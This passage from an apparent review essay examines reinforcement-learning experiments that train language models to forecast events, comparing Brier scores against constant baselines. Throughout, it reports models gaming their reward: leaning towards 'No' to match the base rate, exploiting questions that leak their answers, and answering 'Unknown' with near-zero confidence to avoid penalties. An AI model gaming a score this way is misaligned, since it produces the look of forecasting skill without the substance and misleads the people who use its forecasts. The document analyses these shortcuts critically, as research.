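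A proper score also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of a set of questions have a 10% chance of resolving Yes and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart does best by answering 30% to every question, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. One who can tell them apart lowers that to 0.17. So once a model has learned the Yes rate, it can improve further only by finding something that separates likely events from unlikely ones. This is a good reason to expect outcome training to teach more than the Yes rate, but the score improves just as much if the model uses the length of the deadline as if it uses the state of trade talks, provided both separate the questions equally well.

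The blog post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* argues that imitating human text brings a model to about the human level, and that reinforcement learning can take it further. Its author thinks that coding and mathematics, where most such training has been done, are too narrow to take a model past that level.

### A small model trained on Polymarket questions

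Later work most often builds on an experiment that Turtel and colleagues published in 2025. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. They combined the 10,000 Polymarket questions with 100,000 that their company's software had generated. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while trading was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. Every training question had resolved before the earliest test question.

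The best results came from ReMax, an algorithm related to GRPO that compares each rollout's score with a learned estimate of its expected score. The Brier scores on 1,265 later Polymarket questions were as follows.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| The model after training, averaging seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| o1, a much larger OpenAI model | 0.202 |
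| Polymarket's price at the time | 0.151 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model also overtook o1, which was a striking result in 2025 for a model of its size.

However, a constant forecaster would also score 0.190 if about 25.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, and the paper reports neither the Yes rate nor a constant baseline. At a Yes rate of 35%, the constant forecaster would score 0.228, well behind the trained model, but at 20% it would score 0.160 and win comfortably. Traders are unlikely to have done worse than a constant forecaster, so the Yes rate was probably above 18.5%, where a constant forecaster would match the market's score of 0.151. (The same reasoning applies in reverse if most questions resolved Yes.) But at any Yes rate from 18.5% to 25.5%, the trained model would have done no better than a constant forecaster.

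An earlier version of the paper, which used 3,300 test questions, gives more detail on where the gain came from. The model's calibration error fell from 0.118 to 0.042, about the same as the market's, but its Brier score stayed well behind the market's (0.193 against 0.162). The model must therefore have been worse than the market at telling which events would happen. Training on the extra 100,000 questions made little difference to a single ReMax model, whose score went from 0.197 to 0.195, a change that could easily be chance. The model may have quickly learned how high its probabilities should be and then had little left to gain. However, the plateau may reflect the method more than a limit on what outcomes can teach, since a modified form of GRPO improved from 0.206 to 0.197 with the larger set.

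### Honest probabilities need more than a proper score

Turtel and colleagues also found that training with a proper score does not guarantee sensible probabilities. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On the question of whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron that day, the model's response described the chance as "almost zero". In another case, the model gave a probability of 1 even though its response included the possibility that it was missing something.

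GRPO led to extreme forecasts because it divides by the spread of scores, which weakens the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. Without that step, only 7.9% of forecasts were so extreme, but the model then developed other faults, such as switching to Chinese mid-sentence. The team added penalties for gibberish, text in other languages and missing explanations. With these penalties and the full set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

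A low share of extreme forecasts can reflect sensible caution, but a forecaster that always answered 25% would make none. Singh and colleagues report that in practice this kind of training makes calibration worse. The advocates' results therefore depend on getting the training method right as well as the reward.

### Betting against the market

Turtel and colleagues simulated a bet on every test question to see whether the forecasts contained information that market prices didn't. The simulation bought a share that paid $1 for Yes if the model's probability was above the market price, and the equivalent share in No if it was below. Each purchase cost an extra cent to account for fees.

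The trained model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets. Its bets did no better than chance when traders were confident. Nearly all the profit came from questions that traders priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (95% confidence interval: 8.0 to 15.7) and returned about 20%.

The team takes this as evidence that the model adds information beyond the market's. The pattern is plausible, since news is most useful to a bettor when traders are undecided. The interval is also far enough from zero that luck is an unlikely explanation, unless many of the questions depended on the same events.

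But a forecaster that always answered 25% would have bet No on all of those questions. It would have matched the model's results if questions priced near 50% resolved Yes only about 38% of the time. That would require traders to be quite badly calibrated in that price range, which is possible on small markets. Comparing the model's profit with that of always betting No would show whether the model did better. Every model in the simulation, including the untrained one, also made some profit even when it had to bet on every question, so some of these prices may have been easy to beat.

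### Questions from one source, tests from another

*Future-as-Label* includes a test on questions from a different source than the training questions. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions from their frozen-archive pipeline, with the log score as the reward. The training forecasts were dated between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested the model on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus.

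| | Generated questions: Brier score | Generated questions: calibration error | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Median of seven forecasts from it | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

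The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of several forecasts barely helped, so the gain did not come from smoothing out random variation. Turtel and colleagues also fixed the length of training in advance, so they could not pick the version that happened to do best on the test. The improvement was larger on Metaculus questions (27%) than on the generated questions (19%). They suggest that the press covers the events on Metaculus more fully, which would give the model more information.

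This is good evidence that the model learned more than how a particular question generator phrases its questions. It could still have learned to expect No, which is usually the right answer on Metaculus too. The untrained model scored almost the same as answering 50% every time, so it had plenty of room to improve just by expecting No more often.

*Future-as-Label* also doesn't report Yes rates. A constant forecaster would match the trained model if about 23% of the Metaculus questions and 27% of the generated ones resolved Yes. Both rates are plausible. In the Metaculus tournament that Mantic used for its baseline, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved Yes, and in the generated test set that the same group later used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% did. If the rates were similar here, a constant forecaster would have scored about 0.153 on the Metaculus questions, better than the trained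 model, and 0.204 on the generated ones, slightly worse than the trained model.

### Research before the forecast

Mantic's experiment, which the company describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, gave the model far more to reason from. Research agents searched the news and wrote a briefing for each of about 10,000 generated questions. The briefing on whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, for instance, covered the military build-up in the Caribbean, Trump's statements and the Venezuelan economy. The model being trained, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, read each briefing and made the forecast.

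The model also had to forecast by describing several scenarios in which the event might occur, giving each a weight and its own spread of possible dates. A tool combined them into one curve showing the chance that the event would have happened by any given date, and read off the value at the question's deadline. This method builds in the rule that a later deadline cannot make an event less likely, so the model does not have to learn it from the outcomes.

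When the model had the briefings and the tool, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models that Mantic compared. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the model's score stayed below the 38.6 that the untrained model got with them.

The model without briefings gained less than half as much as the model with them, which suggests that most of the improvement came from making better use of the material. If training had taught only the Yes rate, we would expect the model without briefings to gain at least as much, because it needs no news to learn that most questions resolve No. However, Mantic removed the briefings and the tool together, so we can't tell from its result which of them mattered. Training may also partly have taught the model to set the scenario curves at a more realistic level.

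The test set was also small, with 113 questions according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Mantic's follow-up (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026). On Mantic's scale, doubling the probability assigned to an event that then happens adds 100 points to the score for that question, or about 0.9 points to the average over all 113. About eight such changes would therefore equal the whole gain from training.

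The dates are also a concern, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions resolved between May and July 2025. Some of the training briefings therefore described the world after the test events had been decided. The effect may be slight, since the two sets shared no questions and a model learns facts only slowly from this kind of reward. Turtel's team avoided the problem by using only training questions that resolved before the test began.

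### Forecasts that differ from other models'

Mantic also asked whether its trained model was useful when combined with others. Averaging forecasts helps only if they disagree. Aitchison and colleagues show that, under the Brier score, the error of the average forecast exactly equals the members' average error minus the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the average. Suppose one forecaster says 10%, another says 50% and the event does not happen. Their errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast of 30% has an error of 0.09. This is 0.04 lower because each forecast was 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2² is 0.04.

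Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining them improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the trained model improved it by about 2.7 points, and the trained model had 56% of the weight in the best mixture of the three. When the team tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, the best combination used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out the trained model made the score 0.6 points worse, while leaving out Grok 4 made it 1.7 points worse.

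A forecaster that ignored the news would also disagree with the others, and including it could help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. But more than half the weight seems a lot for a model that did only that, particularly one that scored as well as Gemini on its own. The exact weights are less certain, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combinations on the same 113 questions they used to score them. They give no confidence intervals and advise trusting the order of the models more than the size of each contribution. A loss of 0.6 points is smaller than the effect of doubling one forecast.

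### Training the model to search

In these experiments the model could use only what someone else had collected for it. Afifi and colleagues argue that earlier training has "evidently improved the forecasting priors of models" but left them dependent on the material supplied. A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before looking at the evidence in a particular case. Better priors are a real improvement, but a model would also acquire them by learning base rates, whether from events in the world or from the answers to its training questions. Afifi and colleagues favour outcome training, but many sceptics would accept their description of the earlier results.

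To fix this, they used the reward to train the model's research as well. They trained a Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, allowing up to ten steps and three searches per question. At each step, the model could search the web, open a page, fetch a financial or economic series, or submit its forecast. After one pass through the questions, its calibration error on the test set fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It submitted a forecast nearly every time, up from 79%, and attempted 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8.

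Afifi and colleagues see the fall in searches as discipline, because the trained model repeats fewer searches after getting nothing useful. It could also mean that the model relies more on its priors. Another of their runs gives some evidence for this, because calibration error fell by a similar proportion, from 0.170 to 0.103, with search switched off entirely. A model therefore doesn't need to learn to search to get this kind of improvement. The trained searcher's Brier score was also still slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was clearer on the 104 questions that traders priced between 30% and 70%, at 0.274 against 0.281, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on those questions, better than both models.

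The record of a single forecast is more encouraging. The trained model's 20% for a meeting between Trump and Iran drew on newer evidence, although it was described above as resting on material nearly two years old. After the blocked pages, the model searched once more, found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 about negotiations over a new nuclear agreement, and raised its estimate from 8% to 75%. It then read a summary of the article and lowered its estimate to 20%, because the talks were going through intermediaries and the question required Trump to be there in person. Claude Opus 4.5 found reports of indirect talks in February and submitted 35%, while traders put the probability at 11%.

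This is recognisably reasoning about an event, although one example chosen by the team can't show that training produced it. The example also poses a difficulty for the advocates, because the model's opening guess of 15% would have scored better than the forecast it reached by research. If this had been a training question, the reward would have favoured a rollout that stopped at the first guess. Good research should score better over many questions, but how many it takes depends on how much research usually improves the forecast.

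### Evidence from live tests

Most of these results are backtests, which test models on questions that have already resolved. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a forum version of the blog post on superhuman forecasting, likewise reports that a trained DeepSeek model did far better than larger commercial models on 100 resolved Metaculus questions.

Live results for outcome-trained models are scarcer and mixed. Lightning Rod, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, reports that its Foresight v3 model scores close to the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) on ForecastBench, and that Google's Gemini is the only AI entry ahead of it, by a small margin. That is impressive for a model that runs on a single graphics processor, but the ranking doesn't show how much of its skill came from training on outcomes.

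*Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* compares a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained by reinforcement learning with simpler baselines in a live Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The trained model did worse on yes-or-no questions, scoring −0.7 against 2.4 (always answering 50% scores 0), but better on questions with numerical answers, scoring 14.6 against 9.3. The author warns that the sample was small. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus as of May 2026, though that gap is mostly evidence about bots in general, not about this kind of training.

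### What a constant forecaster could not have produced

Mantic's baseline of always answering 18.8% scored 22.3, implying that about 23% of the test questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew this in advance and gave every question the same probability would still have scored only about 23, half the trained model's score.

A second experiment reports the same baseline. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a worked example for users of the company's training service. It trains two models on 1,024 questions from Prophet Arena, a collection based on prediction markets, and tests them on 256 questions about later events. The models receive a fixed set of reference material for each question and cannot search. Converted to Brier scores, the results are:

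| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Always the Yes rate of the training questions | 0.229 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

Both models beat the constant forecaster before training and at every later check. The size of the improvement is less certain, because GLM-5.3's score worsened to 0.194 partway through training before recovering to 0.159 at the next check, and because the 256 questions are not all independent. One event can supply many of them, such as one for each possible result of a football match. Still, in both this experiment and Mantic's, the trained models clearly distinguished between events, as they had to some extent before training.

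Ye and colleagues come closest to isolating what training added. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled. They used 1,028 Polymarket events, some with more than two possible answers. They summed the squared errors over all possible answers, so their Brier scores run from 0 to 2. On later events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626.

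To separate finding evidence from using it, they then saved the articles that the original and trained models had retrieved, and asked several models to forecast from each set without further searching.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the original model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
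| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. It was already ahead by 0.035 without articles, so more than half of its advantage may not come from reading the news. Giving every answer an equal probability scores 0.771 on this benchmark. Without articles, the original model did worse than that, and the trained model did about the same. Learning not to be confident without evidence would be enough to explain the 0.035 gain.

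All four models forecast better with the articles the trained model had found than with the original model's, by 0.011 to 0.016, and the differences were statistically significant. Claude and GPT had no part in the training, so the trained model's articles must have contained more useful information about the events. The model could not have learned to find such articles just by learning the Yes rate or becoming more cautious. The effect is small, about a fifth of the total improvement from the original model with its own articles to the trained model with its own.

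## The view that the training questions decide what is learned

Sceptics and advocates of outcome training disagree about what the reward teaches. Other researchers think the answer depends on the training questions, because the same reward could teach a shortcut on one set and forecasting skill on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view and tests parts of it. Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping co-wrote both this paper and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which supplied much of the sceptics' evidence about flawed question sets.

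### The trouble with Yes or No

Chandak and colleagues object to Yes/No questions because a model has about a 50% chance of answering them correctly even when its reasoning is wrong. Training then reinforces bad reasoning along with good. They prefer free-form questions, such as who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, which the model answers with a name or phrase. A model that reasons badly is unlikely to produce the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko.

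Rewarding bad reasoning at random does less harm than this argument suggests, because luck cancels out over many questions. It slows learning down without pulling it in a wrong direction. But the 50% figure assumes that the answers split evenly, and the problem is worse when they don't. If 27% of questions resolve Yes, a rollout that leans towards No for a bad reason scores well 73% of the time, and training will consistently favour such reasons. The main weakness of Yes/No questions is that one habit is rewarded across the whole set, whereas no single name is the right answer to many free-form questions.

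A model trained on free-form questions can still pick up other habits, such as naming whoever the news mentions most. Chandak and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern in their trained model's mistakes. When asked which team Chelsea would face in the round of 16 at the 2025 Club World Cup, the model chose Bayern Munich, the strongest-looking team in the relevant group, with 40% confidence. The correct answer was Benfica. The researchers class this as a reasoning failure, but 40% on the favourite looks like a fair forecast.

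The team's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, also reports that 81% of the questions in Prophet Arena are about sport, so a model trained on them would probably learn rules of thumb about sport. Thinking Machines took the training questions for its worked example from Prophet Arena, and much of the improvement it found may therefore be on questions about sport.

### From 248,000 articles to 52,000 questions

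To get enough free-form questions, Chandak and colleagues generated them from 248,321 news articles that five outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote up to three questions per article, each with a background note, criteria for settling it and an answer of one to three words taken from the article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected any question that the article didn't clearly settle and kept only the best remaining question from each article.

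| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 744,963 |
| Judged valid by the second model | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers rewritten or removed | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers removed | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The finished dataset is called OpenForesight. As a check, the team gave another model each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. About 45% of the answers are people's names and another 20% are places.

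Any fixed set of questions goes out of date as newer models are trained on data that includes the outcomes, but others can rerun the pipeline. Ye and colleagues did so with news from August 2025 to February 2026 to train a comparison model for *AlphaBet*.

The pipeline starts from reported events, so its questions presuppose that something happened. For example, "Who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July?" implies that somebody will be confirmed by then. A person asking in advance would also have wanted to know whether parliament would vote at all, and a model can't learn to judge that from questions of this kind.

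### Questions that contained their answers

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the first model's instructions forbade this. The second model eliminated about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a text search removed the rest.

Chandak and colleagues then measured the effect of this cleaning by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three versions of the data with identical settings. They tested it on 207 later questions drawn from The Guardian. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaked answers removed improved them, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more.

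This is the most direct evidence that the questions can decide whether the same reward helps or harms. The paper suggests that the model got worse "perhaps due to shortcut learning", and the blog post attributes the result to it. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, says more firmly that unfiltered questions make models worse "by teaching shortcuts". This is plausible, because rewarding a model for finding the answer in the question does little to teach it to use the news, and the model may go on picking phrases out of questions that don't contain the answer. But Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, for instance by counting how often the model copied words from the question. Removing the leaked answers was enough to reverse the result, which supports the claim that they did the harm, but not any particular account of how.

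A text search also misses hints that don't contain the answer. One question was who would, by 23 July 2025, give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors. The news extracts described a similar demand, with a 72-hour deadline, from Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. Before training, the model named her with about 95% confidence. Later in training, it used the background note's mention of directives from the Secretary of State and correctly named Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence.

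Chandak and colleagues present this as a case of the model going from incorrect to correct. The model did read more carefully, but the note it read was written by a language model that already had the answer. Someone asking the question in advance might not have known which official to mention. They don't report a question-only test, which would show how much the remaining wording reveals about the answer.

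Answers can also leak through the evidence. For each question, the model received up to five extracts from articles published at least a month before the recorded settling date. But newspapers often report events late, so some questions had been settled long before that date. For its final test set, the team used a model with web search to find the true dates, and dropped more than a third of the questions it checked because they had been settled before May 2025. It skipped this step for the training questions because of the cost. If a similar share of the training questions had the wrong date, some of the training rewarded the model for finding an answer that was already in the news.

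### Free-form questions against Yes/No questions

Scoring a free-form forecast requires a different formula. The model gives one answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Higher is better here, and an answer given with no confidence scores 0. If the answer has a chance t of being right, the expected score is

2tq − q²

This is highest when q equals t, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence, and the best expected score is t².

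Chandak and colleagues used this score to compare three training sets of 20,000 questions each. The Yes/No questions came from the forecasting site Manifold, and the free-form questions came from Forbes articles. They tested the models on the Guardian questions and on Yes/No questions from Metaculus.

| Training questions | Free-form score | Effect on Metaculus questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
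| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |
| 20,000 Yes/No | 0.004 | Improved |

Some of the gain from free-form training came from learning how confident to be overall. Before training, the model named the right answer 19.3% of the time. If it had reported 19.3% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.193², or 0.037, without answering any more questions correctly. That accounts for about half of the rise from −0.009 to 0.086. A better overall confidence level doesn't explain the rest. After training, the model was right 22.4% of the time, and giving every answer the same confidence would have scored at most 0.050. To score 0.086, it must have been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It may already have had some of that ability before training, hidden by overconfidence.

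The two training sets are the same size but differ in most other ways. The free-form training questions came from the same kind of pipeline as the free-form test questions, while people on one website wrote the Manifold questions. The Manifold questions also went back five years. Qwen3-8B seems to know about events up to some point in 2023 or 2024, so it would already have known the answers to many of them and could have earned rewards from memory. Yes/No questions about events it didn't know about might have taught it more.

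In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents trained only on Yes/No questions also improved on a daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. These agents searched for information themselves, whereas Chandak's model read extracts that someone else had selected. Learning to search well would help with questions of any format, which may explain why the two results differ.

Free-form training may have failed to help on Metaculus because its questions assume the event will happen. A model trained to name the next prime minister has not practised judging whether the government will change. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 2,000 Yes/No questions from Metaculus to the 52,183 free-form ones when training their final model, OpenForecaster-8B. They put the Yes/No questions at the end of training in separate batches, and report that keeping the two formats apart was crucial.

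Such a small addition could be enough to teach the model how to forecast Yes/No events, and it would certainly be enough to teach it that most Metaculus questions resolve No. On 449 later Metaculus questions, OpenForecaster-8B beat DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but trailed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The paper gives 50% as the accuracy of a naive baseline, but always answering No would beat that if most of these questions resolved No, so the result can't show whether the model learned to forecast events or only learned the base rate.

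### When the best answer is "Unknown"

The model learned one shortcut from the reward rather than from the choice of questions. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the free-form score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Giving that guess with 10% confidence has an expected score of only 0.01, while "Unknown" scores 0 with no risk. Comparing rollouts adds to the problem. If eight rollouts each have an independent 10% chance of being right, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time. When that happens, the least confident rollout scores highest, so training moves the model closer to answering "Unknown".

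To fix this, the team added one point for a correct answer, whatever the confidence. In the example, this raises the expected reward for guessing from 0.01 to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and got more answers right, and its free-form score was no worse. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model so overconfident that it scored below zero, which is worse than it would have done by answering "Unknown" to every question.

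Answering "Unknown" to a free-form question is like giving every yes-or-no question the same probability, since both are safe and require no thought about the event. Free-form questions had removed the model's habit of expecting No, but on the hardest questions the reward led it into the habit of answering "Unknown".

### How far the improvement carried over

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on 302 questions from May to August 2025. They took the questions from five outlets that had supplied no training questions, including Al Jazeera and Time, and used a different language model to write them. OpenForecaster-8B got the best free-form score of the models compared, ahead of gpt-oss-120b. It was right 33% of the time, more often than Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with almost thirty times as many parameters.

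This makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the habits of one newspaper or one question writer, although different language models may write questions in similar ways. The model may also have picked up facts. It went through the training questions five times, and many of the answers were names of people in the news up to April 2025. Learning who held which office by then would help with questions about the following summer, but it is different from learning to reason about events.

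Training on larger parts of OpenForesight also steadily improved Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, eventually raising its accuracy by 25 percentage points. By contrast, adding 100,000 generated questions had barely helped Turtel's best method. But Llama had never had this kind of reinforcement learning before, so some of its gain may have come from learning to work through a problem at all.

OpenForecaster-8B had the highest accuracy by a wide margin on FutureX, an outside benchmark. Chandak and colleagues used only 86 FutureX questions, so a margin of several points could be luck. The result is still a useful check on the main one, because the questions came from a different source and were Yes/No or multiple-choice.

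The model's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other academic subjects. The team suggests using the improved calibration to get a model to flag uncertain answers. But the improvement may reflect only lower confidence overall, not a better understanding of events.

The paper's claims about consistency need more caution. According to its main text, training reduced logical contradictions between forecasts by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in its appendix show falls of only 15% and 4%. Contradictions fell for most kinds of question but rose by 46% and 37% for negation, where the forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. A model that had learned a bias towards No would fail this check more often, because it would give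 low probabilities to both versions. That may explain the rise, but the published figures don't show whether the sums were too low or too high.

### Sets with as many Yes answers as No

Balancing the answers also makes the Yes rate less useful. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) does this with 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The hypotheses cover three fields, and half of those in each field are true.

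The best constant forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.25, and a model can do better only by telling true hypotheses from false ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could do this to some extent, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their Brier scores were not significantly better than the constant forecast's.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of a Qwen model, and all three had Brier scores below 0.25 in every field. The best score, 0.177, came from a version trained with supervised learning to output a number directly. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward, and were better calibrated. Of these two, the one that answered without writing out its reasoning did slightly better, so the model did not need written reasoning to use what it had learned.

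The team also measured whether the models changed their forecasts by the right amount when given a new result. Before training, the version without written reasoning changed its forecasts about eight times as much as it should have. After reinforcement learning, the changes were close to the right size. Learning the share of true hypotheses could not have produced this improvement.

However, balancing doesn't stop a model from learning the Yes rate. When Igoe and colleagues trained the supervised version on two fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. They point out that the calibration may have carried over because all three fields have the same 50:50 balance, so the average probability the model had learned was also right for the new field. OpenForecaster-8B's better calibration on academic tests could have a similarly simple cause.

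Real questions are seldom balanced. If 15% of the questions on some site resolve Yes, a model that has learned to centre its forecasts on 50% will start far too high. Even when the whole set is balanced, a model can exploit differences between groups within it, like the gap between data-series questions and the rest in ForecastBench. Igoe and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by balancing each field separately, but questions about world events fall into many more groups that a model could recognise.

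### Removing questions that the evidence can't answer

If the available news contains nothing relevant to a question, even a perfect reasoner can do no better than a base rate. Training on such questions rewards a model for ignoring the evidence, so leaving them out might help. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a screen that removes these questions, although their stated aim was to find questions suited to forecasting from evidence.

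They started with settled Polymarket events and an archive of 18.8 million news articles. For each event, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 8 to 14 search queries, about half for direct evidence and half for background and similar past cases. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the 15 best articles from these searches were sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient for an informed forecast. It rejected events without sufficient evidence, as well as events whose articles appeared to reveal the outcome. The two checks removed 439 of 1,777 training events and 148 of 378 test events.

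Their tests of 12 existing models support the reasoning behind such a screen. The models forecast each event on several dates, searching the news again each time. Their Brier scores improved by 0.071 on average (on a scale from 0 to 2) between dates when the most new evidence appeared, compared with 0.007 when the least appeared. Without access to news, their forecasts hardly improved as the event approached. So when little new evidence appears, a model has little to learn from except general expectations.

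Nobody has yet shown that the screen changes what a model learns. The team trained a model only by having it imitate a larger model's forecasts, and did not compare screened with unscreened questions. *AlphaBet* may provide indirect evidence, because its model learned to find more useful articles after training on events that had probably passed the screen. It used 1,028 events, the same number that *Forecast-Dojo* gives for the same seven months. But no one has trained the same model on the rejected events.

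The screen also checks the evidence only once, two days before the event closes. A model that forecasts the same event weeks earlier may find nothing relevant, in which case the base rate will again be its best answer.

An earlier filter in the same pipeline could introduce a new shortcut. To remove trivial questions, it drops events where traders gave the actual outcome an average probability above about 95%. Suppose traders are 97% sure of the result in each of 100 events and are right in 97 of them. The filter removes those 97 and keeps the three surprises. A model trained on the remaining events could learn that outcomes traders consider nearly certain usually don't happen. Dropping every event where traders were nearly certain, whether or not they were right, would avoid this.

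### Half-remembered events and invented ones

All these methods depend on events that the model's pretraining data doesn't cover, which limits them to a short recent period. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained on such a period may learn patterns specific to it, such as how economic indicators behave in a boom. Older events would add variety, but a model that remembers an outcome can answer without searching or reasoning. The paper proposes two ways around this problem.

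The first is to use facts that models remember poorly, especially comparisons. A model may know two research papers well without knowing which paper's method did better on a certain test. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others, in which models without special training predicted such results correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. After training on 7,000 pairs of ideas, a system that could also look up earlier papers predicted the result correctly for about 77% of later pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest questions of this kind about rival products, similar companies and the citations papers will receive.

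Comparisons also help with the problem of base rates. Putting the two items in random order makes each answer correct half the time, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the first. It could still learn to favour the more famous company or the longer paper. Lee and colleagues say it is still an open question whether training on comparisons would improve forecasts of other events.

Their second proposal is to invent events that contradict what the model remembers. For example, they count SpaceX's third Starship launch, in March 2024, as a success. A trainer would choose an earlier date, when the outcome was still uncertain, and give the model real news up to then. For the period after that date, the model would get fabricated articles leading up to a failed launch, such as reports of engine trouble. The correct forecast would then depend on the articles, and a model that relied on memory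 would get it wrong. Trainers would decide how often to reverse an event based on how likely each outcome had seemed on that date, so that failures don't become too common.

This would penalise a forecaster for ignoring the evidence, but it could also teach a false picture of the news. A language model writing articles that lead up to a failure will probably include signs of trouble, whereas many real reports of engine trouble are followed by successful launches. A forecaster trained on such articles might learn to treat every warning as decisive. It could also learn to recognise fabricated articles by their style and reverse its answer whenever it saw one. Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the articles are consistent and read like real news, but they have not tried the method.

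Lee and colleagues also put less weight on careful filtering than Chandak and colleagues do. They support gathering far more data, even if some of it is poor, and point out that Turtel's models improved without strict selection of questions. The OpenForesight experiments suggest a limit to that approach, since training on 30,000 questions with leaked answers did more harm than good. But a text search could find the worst fault in those questions. Nobody has measured as directly the harm from subtler faults, such as a background note that hints at the answer or a set in which most answers are No.

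## The view that relying on base rates is good forecasting

A model that expects little to change may be forecasting well. Psychologists have spent half a century trying to get human forecasters to pay more attention to base rates. Xu and colleagues, however, warn that outcome-only rewards may encourage "base-rate policies" in some training set-ups, and they list this with the other drawbacks of such rewards.

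### How people neglect base rates

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 114 graduate students a short description of another student, Tom W., based on personality tests. He was intelligent and orderly, wrote dull prose with occasional flashes of science fiction, and had little sympathy for other people. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, even though a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The students who read the description thought so despite expecting predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

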